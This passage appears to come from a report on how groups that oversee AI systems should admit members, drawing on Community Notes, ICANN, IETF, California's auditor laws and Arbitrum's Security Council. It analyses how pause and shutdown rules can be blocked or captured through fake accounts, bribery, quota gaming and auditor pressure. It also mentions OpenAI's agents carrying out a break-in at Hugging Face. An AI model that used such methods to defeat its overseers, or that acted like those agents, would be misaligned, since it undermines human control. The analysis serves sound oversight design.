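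X first decided which notes to show by majority. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, recount, and told its users that a note now needed support from people with different points of view. The basic model predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

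A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software looks for the values that best reproduce all recorded ratings. It can infer a rater's politics only from past ratings, but the viewpoint number it calculates corresponds closely to the left-right spectrum, as *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out. *Request a Note* (2025) describes the helpfulness term as measuring how broadly raters find a note useful, and the slant term as measuring how far they diverge. Only the helpfulness term counts towards publication, and in the main version of the model it must exceed 0.4.

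In a simplified case, the average and leniency terms add up to 0.3, and each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side call a note helpful and ten on the other side call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2, so the note stays hidden despite 90% support. A second note gets 80% support on each side. Its slant is zero and its helpfulness is 0.5, so X shows it, although the first note would have done better under majority rule. The real model also pulls the values for notes with few ratings towards zero.

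An oversight pool could benefit from a way of counting votes that tends to treat a thousand accounts that always vote together as one viewpoint rather than as broad agreement. A patient attacker could still build accounts on both sides, give them a plausible record of disagreement, and have them agree on a vote that mattered.

The notes that get displayed seem to be good. Medical professionals who checked 205 notes on COVID-19 found 97% of them accurate, in a 2024 study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite. The crowd has professional help, since about a third of notes cite at least one professional fact-checking source. *Fact-check?* (2026) provides a rougher check, using 19,042 posts that X users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify. When its figures are combined, about 7% of the posts that Grok judged false carried a displayed note, against 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok can be wrong,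 and over a third of the displayed notes on "true" posts addressed framing or side details without disputing the main claim. Still, the crowd usually flagged the right posts, though it left most of the false ones without a visible note.

Most notes are never published. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached agreement on publication, and that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. In later data from Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, raters had found 9.4% of notes helpful, while 87.1% still needed more ratings. The share rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. The top 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes.

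These figures are discouraging for an oversight group. If stopping an AI system required bridging support, and nearly nine in ten proposals stalled for lack of it, the system would usually keep running. If keeping it running required that support, the same indecision would usually shut it down. The delay would be nearly three days in either case. Bridging also works least well where people disagree most, and whether to halt a valuable AI system may become one of those issues. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how later ratings can strip a note of its helpful status. A wrong note does little harm because contributors can vote it off the post this way, but a harmful action by an AI system may be impossible to undo.

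AI has eased the shortage of notes. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI writers, whose notes go to the same human raters. Li and Bakker ran one for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average. But X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This was apparently because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

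By June 2026, one AI writer run by the Community Notes team produced 52% of the notes X showed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it used only 22% of the raters' effort, and that the daily number of displayed notes had grown by 86% since AI writers were introduced. The team is assessing its own product, though its data and code are public. An earlier proposal, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), held that people should remain the sole judges of what appears, and they do. But when a single AI system drafts half of what the crowd approves, the crowd can miss what that system misses. Raters cannot approve a warning that nobody has written, so bridging does nothing about bias by omission, as *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system works across languages, points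 out.

X also controls the eligibility rules, the algorithm and the 0.4 threshold. A pool that does not vet its members may still depend on whoever maintains the software that counts its votes.

### Raising the alarm

The evidence above suggests that open pools are slow, and critics say they are inexpert too. Defenders can reply that the pool need not decide anything. Its members can raise alarms, which takes one observant person and no consensus, and a smaller body can judge whether to act.

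Community Notes already uses a version of this to choose which posts AI writers see. Any user can request a note on a post or ask Grok whether the post is true, and both count as signals. Miller and colleagues describe four lists of posts with different thresholds for these signals. The strictest list requires several explicit requests. It contains 428 posts a day and catches 24.3% of the posts on which human writers eventually produce a displayed note. The loosest accepts a single indirect signal, such as one question to Grok. It catches 73.4% of those posts, and the typical post reaches it in about three hours instead of ten. But it contains 24,389 posts a day, so tripling the coverage means reading 57 times as many posts. The largest AI writer uses a screening model to discard 83% of that list before drafting any notes.

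An open alarm for AI systems would face the same trade-off, probably with more noise, because the public can't see most of what happens inside a data centre, whereas anyone can read a post. Staff, contractors and heavy users would supply the useful alarms, though the public could still report effects that nobody inside had noticed.

Accepting the reply means giving up most of the original claim. If a small body decides which alarms to heed, whoever chooses that body can fill it with allies or remove dissenters, and a briber needs to reach only its members. The people who bear the risk can complain but have no authority to act. Only the argument that more people notice more problems still fully holds. The result resembles the IETF, where anyone may speak and appointed leaders approve the outcome.

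A designer could preserve a little more of an open pool's power by giving its alarms an automatic effect. For example, 1,000 alarms might pause the system for an hour while a vetted group meets, with at most one such pause a week. No gatekeeper could withhold this power from the pool. An attacker with unlimited fake participants could pause the system for no more than one hour in every 168, or 0.6% of its running time. But the attacker could also use up the week's pause on Monday, leaving the public without one if something went wrong on Tuesday.

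## The case for vetted members

An alarm that pauses an AI system for an hour is useful only if the overseers can meet within that hour, work out what has happened and decide what to do next. A vetted group of twelve can keep a phone list and a rota for this, but nobody can convene an open group of ten thousand strangers that quickly. Suppose four votes are enough to stop the system, and each of the twelve members independently has a 50% chance of answering an urgent call within ten minutes. At least four will answer in time about 93% of the time.

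Most of the other advantages of vetting also come from knowing who the members are. A gatekeeper can test a known person's grasp of the evidence, ask who pays them and take away their key for misconduct. Without identity checks, a member who loses a key can register another the same day. Knowing the members also lets people harmed by a decision find out who made it. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a bill analysis for California lawmakers, describes a bill passed by the Illinois legislature in 2026 that would make AI auditors just as identifiable. Large AI developers would have to hire outside auditors every year. Each audit report would name the people involved, explain how the auditor handles conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

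### What the gatekeeper checks

Vetting is really several checks, and a gatekeeper can do one of them well while neglecting the rest.

Identity checks keep out fake participants by ensuring that each seat belongs to a different person or body. This is harder with organisations than with people, because two auditing firms may have the same owner, in which case their two seats represent the same opinion.

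Tests of competence guard against honest mistakes, which matter more when the threshold is high. Suppose a group of twelve needs nine heartbeats to keep a system on, and its members judge independently. If each member is right 60% of the time, the group will keep a safe system running only 23% of the time. That rises to 79% if members are right 80% of the time, and to 97% if they are right 90% of the time. The group is much less likely to approve a dangerous system by mistake. Even at 80% accuracy, it would do so only about once in 16,000 decisions. A small group with a high threshold is therefore cautious whoever its members are, but it needs members with very good judgment to keep safe systems running reliably.

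A skilled member may still vote to keep a system running because they own shares in the company or hope to work there. Vetting members for independence is meant to guard against this. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators should have no financial interest in the company they review, and that the individuals doing the work should be free of major conflicts of interest. Vetters can detect shareholdings more easily than friendships or career hopes.

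Members' circumstances also change after they join, so a gatekeeper has to repeat the checks. If each of twelve members has a 5% chance per year of acquiring a serious conflict of interest, such as a new employer or a spouse's job at the developer, about two will have one after four years. The chance that all twelve are free of conflicts by then is under 9%. Repeated checks can also reveal that a member has lost a key or stopped reading the evidence.

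Removal deals with a member who has failed one of these checks, but it also lets the gatekeeper purge dissenters, as advocates of open pools fear. A vetted group can limit this danger by setting its voting threshold as a fixed number rather than a share of members, especially if somebody other than the gatekeeper fills empty seats. Suppose four of the twelve members withhold their heartbeats in protest, and the gatekeeper expels them. Under a 75% threshold, the remaining eight are now the whole group and can switch the system back on. Under a threshold of nine heartbeats, they are one short, and the gatekeeper has to find a compliant replacement first.

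### The keys to the internet's root

The longest-running public example of vetted key holders is the group that protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Since 2010 the top level of the system, called the root, has carried digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. Trust in those signatures depends on a single cryptographic key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, its staff take a device out of a safe and use it to approve the working keys for the coming months. They do this in a scripted "key ceremony", which ICANN films and broadcasts.

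The staff cannot do it without some of the 21 "trusted community representatives", who are volunteers from the technical community around the world. Candidates apply, and ICANN chooses among them, considering their standing and geographical spread. It excludes its own employees and those of Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Fourteen of the representatives are crypto officers, seven for each site. Each officer has the key to a safe-deposit box containing a smartcard, and the device works only with cards from at least three of the seven. The other seven hold parts of a key that protects the backup, and recovering the backup takes five of them.

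In effect, this is a very slow keep-running rule. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would start to reject answers from the root. Five of a site's seven officers would have to stay away to prevent a ceremony there, so preventing ceremonies at both sites would take ten of the fourteen, five from each.

The spare officers make ordinary absences harmless. If each officer independently has a 20% chance of being unable to travel, fewer than three of the seven will be available for only about one ceremony in 200. If all seven had to attend, almost four in five ceremonies would fail.

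Two events other than ordinary absences disrupted the ceremonies in 2020. In February, the lock on a safe at the California site failed, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while locksmiths drilled it open. Then the pandemic kept nearly all the representatives from traveling. For the April ceremony, several of them sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident packaging and followed the proceedings by video. The staff approved nine months of working keys instead of the usual three, so the next ceremony could wait until 2021.

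ICANN could solve both problems because it had weeks to spare, which an oversight group with an hourly heartbeat would not have. The April solution also weakened the check on staff, who for one ceremony held the keys that outsiders normally hold. A group that expects emergencies would do better to agree on such exceptions beforehand than to let the people it oversees propose them during a crisis.

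The root ceremonies are good evidence that volunteers with no stake in an organisation will turn up reliably for years, and that a gatekeeper can select them without much complaint. They are weak evidence about judgement, because a crypto officer confirms that staff have followed a script, while a member of an AI oversight group would have to decide whether an AI system is dangerous, perhaps while its owner loses money by the minute.

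### California's route to licensed auditors

California lawmakers considered several bills that would have required independent audits of AI systems, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. According to an Assembly committee's analysis, the main obstacle appeared to be "the absence of a robust framework for determining who may conduct audits". Technology trade associations had raised a similar concern in a letter opposing one of the bills. They wanted auditors to be vetted for certified expertise and to face consequences for misconduct, and they described the existing supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent".

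StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that two laws followed in September. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 adds a higher tier, independent verification organisations. In the version of SB 813 that the committee analysed, an ordinary auditor checks whether a system meets the minimum state law requires. A verification organisation must also be able to judge whether a system goes substantially beyond that minimum, identify foreseeable risks and say whether the system needs continued monitoring after release.

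That version of the bill lists what a new state commission must consider in writing procedures to suspend or remove an auditor:

- failure to follow the relevant standards;
- material misrepresentations in audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence into question.

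The last item is broad enough to cover misconduct that nobody foresaw, but an official could also use it against an auditor who keeps delivering unwelcome findings. Much therefore depends on who sits on the commission. The bill gave it seven members, five of them appointed by the governor, and reserved two of those five seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. Encode, an advocacy group, objected to the governor's dominance, and the bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee make one appointment each.

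The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It contrasted the commission with standards bodies that bring together thousands of specialists. The committee suggested more staff, or working groups that would draft standards for the commission to adopt. Specialists would then do much of the technical work, so commissioners would need to know which specialists to trust more than they would need to know how to test a model.

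A week after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed them up and to recommend further measures by 16 November, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In response, California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says the state should set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

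Under the recommendations, the state would license verification organisations. It could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported. A revocable licence gives the state more power than a registry, which tells the public who the auditors are, because an auditor without a licence could not do the required work. Under a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, a national centre could similarly suspend or revoke licences.

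The licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. State officials, rather than these organisations, could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

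California's auditors would therefore give evidence, and officials would decide under a stop rule. One proposed power comes closer to a keep-running rule. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that supports the plan, Rob Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove their own compliance. If a company could not, a court could forbid further model development until it did. A licensed evaluator's assessment might then matter almost as much as a vote, since a company would struggle to prove compliance if the evaluator objected.

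None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. The timetable looked unrealistic. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, pointed out in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the two-year session had ended on 30 November and all pending bills had died. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would take office.

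Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Until a new law takes effect, SB 813 and AB 1405 remain in force, so California has a legal basis for vetting auditors but does not generally require frontier developers to submit to audits by those it approves.

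### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

A gatekeeper who confirms that an auditor owns no shares in a developer can still miss more ordinary reasons for the auditor to be lenient. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often with the cooperation of the companies that build them. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies keep working with them. Even without a threat, an auditor who expects to need the same company's help next year may describe a serious problem more gently.

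Pressure can also come from the cost of the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. OpenAI paid for the credits, although its own agents had carried out the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but it is awkward for an investigator to depend on resources from the company it is investigating.

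The California report responds that state officials could assign auditors to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose whom to hire. This would remove the most direct reward for leniency. If officials assigned the work by lot or by a fixed rota, writing a harsh report would not reduce an auditor's chance of getting the next assignment. However, the report only suggests that the state consider assignment.

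It would also leave some of the pressure in place. CalMatters reports that the state would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which implies that the companies would keep paying them. Anthropic's June framework suggested using government money or a pooled fund instead, so that no evaluator would depend on any one developer. That would be a useful addition, and computing credits should come from the same fund. The recommendations would also entitle evaluators to the people and information they need, so they would rely less on a company's goodwill. But they would not stop an auditor from hoping for a job at the company later.

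When the state assigns auditors, they also become dependent on the officials who assign them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week the recommendations appeared, and Newsom is widely expected to run for president. An auditor might reasonably wonder whether state officials would welcome a finding that a model was safe. Assigning auditors by lottery or rotation helps here too, because it leaves officials less room to reward the findings they prefer.

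Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every major AI company in depth. If only four organisations could assess a frontier model, revoking one licence would remove a quarter of the available auditors, so officials might let an auditor keep its licence even if they no longer trusted it.

Soft pressure would be worse for members of an oversight group with a keep-running rule than it is for auditors. An auditor writes a report every few months, but a member who withheld a heartbeat could halt a company's machines within the hour, and everyone at the company would know whom to blame. Members who depended on that company for work would find it much easier to let the computer keep signing.

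### One missing key

One member's mistake can also stop a small group from doing its job, and careful selection does little to prevent this. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, could not count the votes in its 2025 election because one trustee lost a key. The association had divided the power to decrypt the votes among several trustees so that none could read the ballots alone, but its system needed every trustee's key. It held the election again, requiring fewer keys to decrypt the votes.

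Vetting members for competence makes them less likely to lose a cryptographic key, but even well-qualified people can lose one, and a rule that requires every member's key then fails. If five trustees each have an independent 2% chance of losing a key before it is needed, a rule that requires all five keys fails about 9.6% of the time. A rule that requires four fails about 0.4% of the time, and one that requires three fails less than 0.01% of the time. However, the three-key rule also allows three dishonest trustees, or a thief who has compromised three honest ones, to do what would otherwise take all five.

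The association lost some time but could repeat its vote. But if an oversight group's stop rule requires every member's vote, one lost key would leave nobody able to stop the system, and the group might not find out until it tried. Regular drills in which members prove that their keys still work, without halting the system, would reveal the loss earlier. A group could also give each member a spare key, though a thief could then steal either one.

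### When everyone passed the same screening

Armed forces that handle nuclear weapons probably vet individuals most strictly. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program applies every part of vetting, from identity to removal, to people whose duties give them access to the weapons or control over them. Before they start, officials review their backgrounds and medical records and interview them. Supervisors then watch for signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, debt or erratic behaviour, and can suspend someone from nuclear duties at once. Crews also work in pairs so that nobody is alone with the controls.

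In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a regular test of job knowledge. Other officers knew about the cheating and did not report it, and the programme's continuing checks did not uncover it. Investigators looking into drug use discovered it when they came across test answers in officers' messages.

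These officers worked on the same base, took the same tests and answered to commanders who treated near-perfect scores as a condition of promotion. An honest officer with a merely good score could expect to fall behind, so cheating spread among people who might never have cheated elsewhere. The screening was meant to catch unreliable individuals, but the problem was the incentives the officers shared. Working in pairs gave little protection because both officers had the same reason to keep quiet.

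The cheating at Malmstrom shows that competence tests can become a formality that everybody helps everybody else to pass, which could also happen in an AI oversight group. If the gatekeeper then relies on the results, twelve certified experts may understand the system far less well than their records suggest. The Malmstrom officers cheated on a test, not in the control room, so the case is not evidence that vetted people will launch missiles without orders.

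Defenders of vetting can reply that this is a reason to vet the group as well as its members. If no institution may fill more than three of the group's twelve seats, no single institution can stop the system by staying silent, and at least three institutions would have to fail together to keep a dangerous system running. Surprise exercises set by outsiders are harder to cheat on than a monthly test that colleagues have already taken. Members are also more likely to report a problem if doing so won't harm their careers.

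If each institution can hold at most three seats, the gatekeeper must find at least four institutions that are competent, independent of the developer and different enough from one another that they don't all share the developer's blind spots. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the gatekeeper may be tempted to fill the seats with people who trained in the same laboratories and still have friends there. On some blockchains, token holders elect the members of the security council, which widens the search, but voters, like gatekeepers, can favour familiar names.

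## The case for open entry followed by selection

Mixed admission lets anyone enter the pool, then fills the few decision-making seats by lottery or election. This keeps the deciding group small enough to respond to an emergency, without a gatekeeper picking its members one by one. The IETF, whose mailing lists anyone may join, has used a lottery as part of choosing its leaders for more than thirty years.

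### A committee drawn by lot

Every year the IETF draws ten volunteers as the voting members of its nominating committee, or NomCom. The committee reviews about half the seats on the IETF's two main leadership bodies, plus a few other posts, and proposes one candidate for each. Another body must confirm the candidate or ask for a different one. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets out the rules, which bar current leaders and IETF staff from volunteering so that the people under review can't help choose themselves.

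Volunteers once had to have attended three of the last five meetings in person. The IETF met only online in 2020 and 2021, and Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, gives the looser rules that followed. A volunteer now needs to meet one of three conditions:

- attendance at three of the last five meetings, where logging in to a single online session counts as attending;
- service as chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years;
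- authorship or editorship of at least two published IETF documents in the past five years.

For three years from 1993, a member of the clergy chose the nominations committee by drawing names from a container, and the chair's spouse did so the following year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a replacement that anyone can check. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names future sources of random numbers, such as government lottery draws. Once the results are out, software joins them into a single string, adds a counter and feeds the result to a hash function, which turns any text into a huge and unpredictable number. The software divides that number by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one gives the position of the first person chosen. With 25 volunteers, a remainder of 16 picks number 17 on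 the list. The software then raises the counter by one and repeats the process with the 24 remaining volunteers, continuing until the seats are full.

The organiser can't know the lottery results when publishing the list, so they can't arrange it to favour a friend. Adding or deleting a name afterwards could change every pick, so Eastlake recommends leaving doubtful names on the list and skipping them if they are picked. He also wants much of the randomness to come from the source that reports last. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over that source could work out which result suited them and push for it. Members of the community then have at least a week to challenge the outcome.

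No more than two members may have the same employer or other main affiliation. If a third person from the same company comes up, the chair skips to the next name. An oversight group of twelve could copy this rule. A company would then need four allied organisations to gather nine votes, but only one to fill the four seats that can block a decision.

The NomCom is good evidence that a technical community can run a verifiable lottery year after year. It is weaker evidence that a group chosen this way could handle emergencies, because the committee has months to work and other bodies check its choices. An oversight group could hold its draw well in advance, but its members might have to decide within the hour, with nobody to check their decisions.

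### What a lottery does to a hostile minority

Suppose 30% of a large pool is hostile and the organiser randomly draws twelve members, nine of whom must agree before the group can act. The chance of drawing exactly k hostile members is C(12, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(12 − k). Summing this for k from nine to twelve gives a 0.17% chance, or about one in 590, that the hostile members can make decisions on their own. But four members are enough to block a decision, and at least four are hostile in about 51% of draws.

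A lottery with a high voting threshold is very good at stopping a minority from taking control of the group, but quite poor at stopping it from blocking decisions. A minority that blocks a vote shuts the system down if the group must vote to keep it running, and keeps it on if the group must vote to stop it.

| Hostile share of the pool | Draws in which it can command nine votes | Draws in which it can block |
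|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 6 million | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.006% | 21% |
| 30% | 0.17% | 51% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 93% |
| 75% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold makes it harder for a hostile faction to block decisions but easier for it to pass them on its own. If seven votes are enough, a faction that makes up 30% of the pool can block in 12% of draws instead of 51%, but it can pass a decision alone in 3.9%. In a group of 100 that needs 75 votes, 26 members can block, and the same faction wins at least that many seats about 84% of the time. A larger group reflects the pool more closely, so increasing its size makes blocking more likely if the hostile share is above a quarter and less likely if it is well below.

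A lottery also makes bribery harder until the draw, because a briber has to pay thousands of people, most of whom will never hold a seat. Afterwards, the group is as easy to bribe as a vetted one of the same size. Redrawing every month would shorten the time in which bribes are useful, and keeping names secret, as the fictional Killswitch design does, would make members harder to find. However, each new draw gives the hostile faction another chance to gain control. With 30% of the pool, it would have about an 18% chance of controlling at least one of 120 monthly groups, compared with 1.7% for yearly draws over the same ten years.

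### When false participants fill the pool

A lottery picks from whoever is on the list, so it gives false names seats in proportion to their numbers. If 10,000 honest people volunteer, an attacker who adds 4,286 false names has 30% of the pool and can block about half the time. With 30,000 false names, the attacker has 75% of the pool and commands the group in 65% of draws. If the whole pool voted instead, and 75% had to agree to keep the system running, the same 30,000 would succeed every time. The lottery therefore helps a little, but the attacker can register more names.

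Duke calculates that, against 300 honest volunteers, an attacker needs 365 of its own, 55% of the pool, for an even chance of winning six of the ten NomCom seats. The limit of two members per organisation makes this harder. Duke assumes that the 300 honest volunteers all come from different organisations, and estimates that three conspiring organisations would need 771 volunteers between them. That estimate looks too high. The chair goes down the list in order, skipping anyone whose organisation already has two seats, and working through that procedure gives a figure below 600.

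The limit works only if people tell the truth about their employers, and the IETF does not routinely check. Duke also concedes that online attendance lets one person do what used to take many people. Someone could register under several identities, log in once under each identity at each of three meetings over about eight months, and have every identity qualify, possibly free of charge. If that person invented a different employer for each identity, the limit would never apply.

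Duke's main safeguard is that people would notice a sudden surge of volunteers whom nobody recognises. He treats such a surge as an early warning of capture, and other IETF bodies can investigate before the committee does much damage. But a surge can be hard to interpret. According to the *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment*, the pool of qualified volunteers jumped from 116 to 266 in a single year for unclear reasons, though nothing suggests an attack. The IETF can tolerate this uncertainty because many of its volunteers have worked together for years. A pool of strangers overseeing an AI system would not have that shared history, so its organisers would have to remove false participants before the draw.

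### Volunteers who misstate who they are

Real people can also lie about themselves to improve their chances. Researchers have studied this in citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public hear evidence and recommend a policy. Organisers send out invitations at random, but some kinds of people accept far more often than others. To correct for this, they set quotas for traits such as age, education and opinion, and a computer picks a panel of volunteers that meets them.

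Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give an example based on a real panel. An assembly on climate policy has ten seats, and two are reserved for people who are less concerned about climate change, to match their 20% share of the population. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, or about 8%. If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person's chance rises to 2 in 5, or 40%. Nobody can check what someone thinks about the climate, and people can guess without inside knowledge which group will be short of volunteers.

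The selection method can make this much worse. Many organisers use an algorithm called Leximin, which raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible so that no volunteer is shut out. Flanigan and colleagues prove that in some pools a single liar can raise their own chance to 100% under Leximin, and a coalition can take almost half of the seats for its own group. This can happen when the quotas allow a common type of volunteer onto the panel only alongside a rare type. To give the common type any chance, Leximin has to choose the rare volunteer every time, so volunteers can gain by pretending to be the rare type.

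An algorithm that instead minimizes the highest selection chance of any volunteer is much harder to exploit, and more so as the pool grows. In tests on eight real panels, Flanigan and colleagues found that just doubling the pool would substantially reduce the gains from lying. But in all eight cases, this method gave at least one volunteer no chance of a seat, which is hard to reconcile with open entry.

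Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise that they call Goldilocks. It minimises this quantity:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The Goldilocks method scores a selection lottery by adding two ratios, the highest volunteer's chance of selection divided by the average chance and the average divided by the lowest. The score is 2 if everyone has the same chance, and 4 if the average is 10%, the highest 20% and the lowest 5%. On real data, Goldilocks kept both the highest and the lowest chances close to the best achievable. No method can completely remove the incentive for volunteers to lie about which groups they belong to while quotas favour some groups over others.

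Quotas could be especially dangerous in an oversight group. Suppose the designers reserve four of twelve seats for people who distrust AI, to make sure somebody is willing to object. Of 10,000 volunteers, 200 say they distrust it, but 160 of those are secretly allies of the developer. If the organisers fill the four seats by lot from those 200, the developer's allies take all four about 41% of the time. If a shutdown needs nine votes, those four could block it. Without the quota, the 160 allies would win four or more of the twelve seats only about once in 35,000 draws. An oversight group that wants a balanced membership would be safer with quotas for things it can check, such as employer or country of residence, than with quotas for opinions.

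### Twelve elected signers

An election with screening chooses people whom others already trust, whereas a lottery may seat someone who has never read a monitoring log. Arbitrum has used screened elections to fill its Security Council, whose seats carry far more immediate power than the NomCom's. Arbitrum is a "layer-2" network, a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for security but processes transactions more cheaply. Its token holders govern it through an organisation called the Arbitrum DAO.

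Any member of the DAO may stand for the council. Candidates first need a minimum level of support from token holders. The Arbitrum Foundation, a legal entity that serves the DAO, then carries out compliance checks and can remove candidates who fail. Token holders elect members from the remaining candidates. Voting power depends on the number of tokens held, so creating false accounts gives no advantage, but wealthy people can buy more influence. That would be hard to justify in a group meant to represent everyone at risk from an AI system.

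The council has twelve members, and in an emergency any nine can change the network's core software without waiting for a DAO vote. L2BEAT, a website that assesses layer-2 networks, sets requirements for the size of such councils and for members from outside the organisation behind the network. Outsiders are most useful when there are enough of them to block a decision, which takes four under Arbitrum's rule, because with only three the nine insiders could act without them.

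### The freeze of April 2026

On 18 April 2026, attackers used a forged message to take tokens worth about $292 million from a system run by Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The system, which moved tokens between blockchains, accepted the message because only one verifier had to approve it. Preliminary findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The attackers used the tokens as collateral to borrow ETH, Ethereum's currency. Of the ETH they borrowed, 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

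The Security Council moved that money without the attackers' private key. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the software that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send instructions appearing to come from someone else's account. The council used this version to transfer the ETH from the attackers' account to an address that only the DAO could control, then restored the original software. These steps formed a single transaction, so either all of them would happen or none would. Other Arbitrum contributors had prepared the code, and the council checked it before signing.

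Arbitrum's notice gives the time of the freeze as 11:26pm Eastern on 21 April. That can't be right, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) is time-stamped 12:26am Eastern that day, some 23 hours earlier. The council most likely acted at 11:26pm Eastern on Monday 20 April, about two days after the theft, when it was already 21 April in Europe.

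Griff Green, a council member, said the council had spent "countless hours" debating technical, practical, ethical and political questions, and that not everyone had voted for the freeze. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve members backed it. Nine is the minimum, so one fewer vote would have blocked the freeze.

#### A vote and a lawsuit

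The council could freeze the ETH on its own, but it let token holders decide who should get it. Aave Labs, Kelp DAO and three other organisations proposed sending it to a fund for victims of the theft. The attackers had borrowed much of the money from Aave, a lending service. A preliminary vote opened on 30 April, and Crypto News Australia's *US Court Freezes Arbitrum Hack Funds, Derails DAO Compensation Plan* reported more than 99% support for the plan.

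Meanwhile, families who had won terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed the same ETH. Their lawyer, Charles Gerstein, served the DAO with a restraining notice dated 30 April by posting it in the DAO's forum the next day, as The Defiant reported in *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. The families held three unpaid judgments worth more than $877 million before interest, according to Unchained. They argued that the hackers were an arm of the North Korean state, so the state had an interest in the stolen ETH and the state's creditors could seize it.

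The notice treated the DAO as a party holding a debtor's property and barred it from moving the ETH. Lee reports in *Arbitrum DAO’s Bid to Return $71.1 Million in Frozen Kelp Hack Funds* that some people in the industry feared individual participants could be personally liable. Aave asked the court to lift the notice or make the families post a $300 million bond, according to Whale Alert's *Aave moves to vacate restraining notice on 30766 ETH*.

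A federal judge in Manhattan then modified the notice so that the DAO could hold a binding vote on transferring the ETH to a wallet controlled by Aave. ZippFeed reports that the order protected anyone who voted or took part in the transfer from being held in contempt of court. In return, Aave agreed to be bound by the notice, so the families' claim would still apply to the ETH after the transfer.

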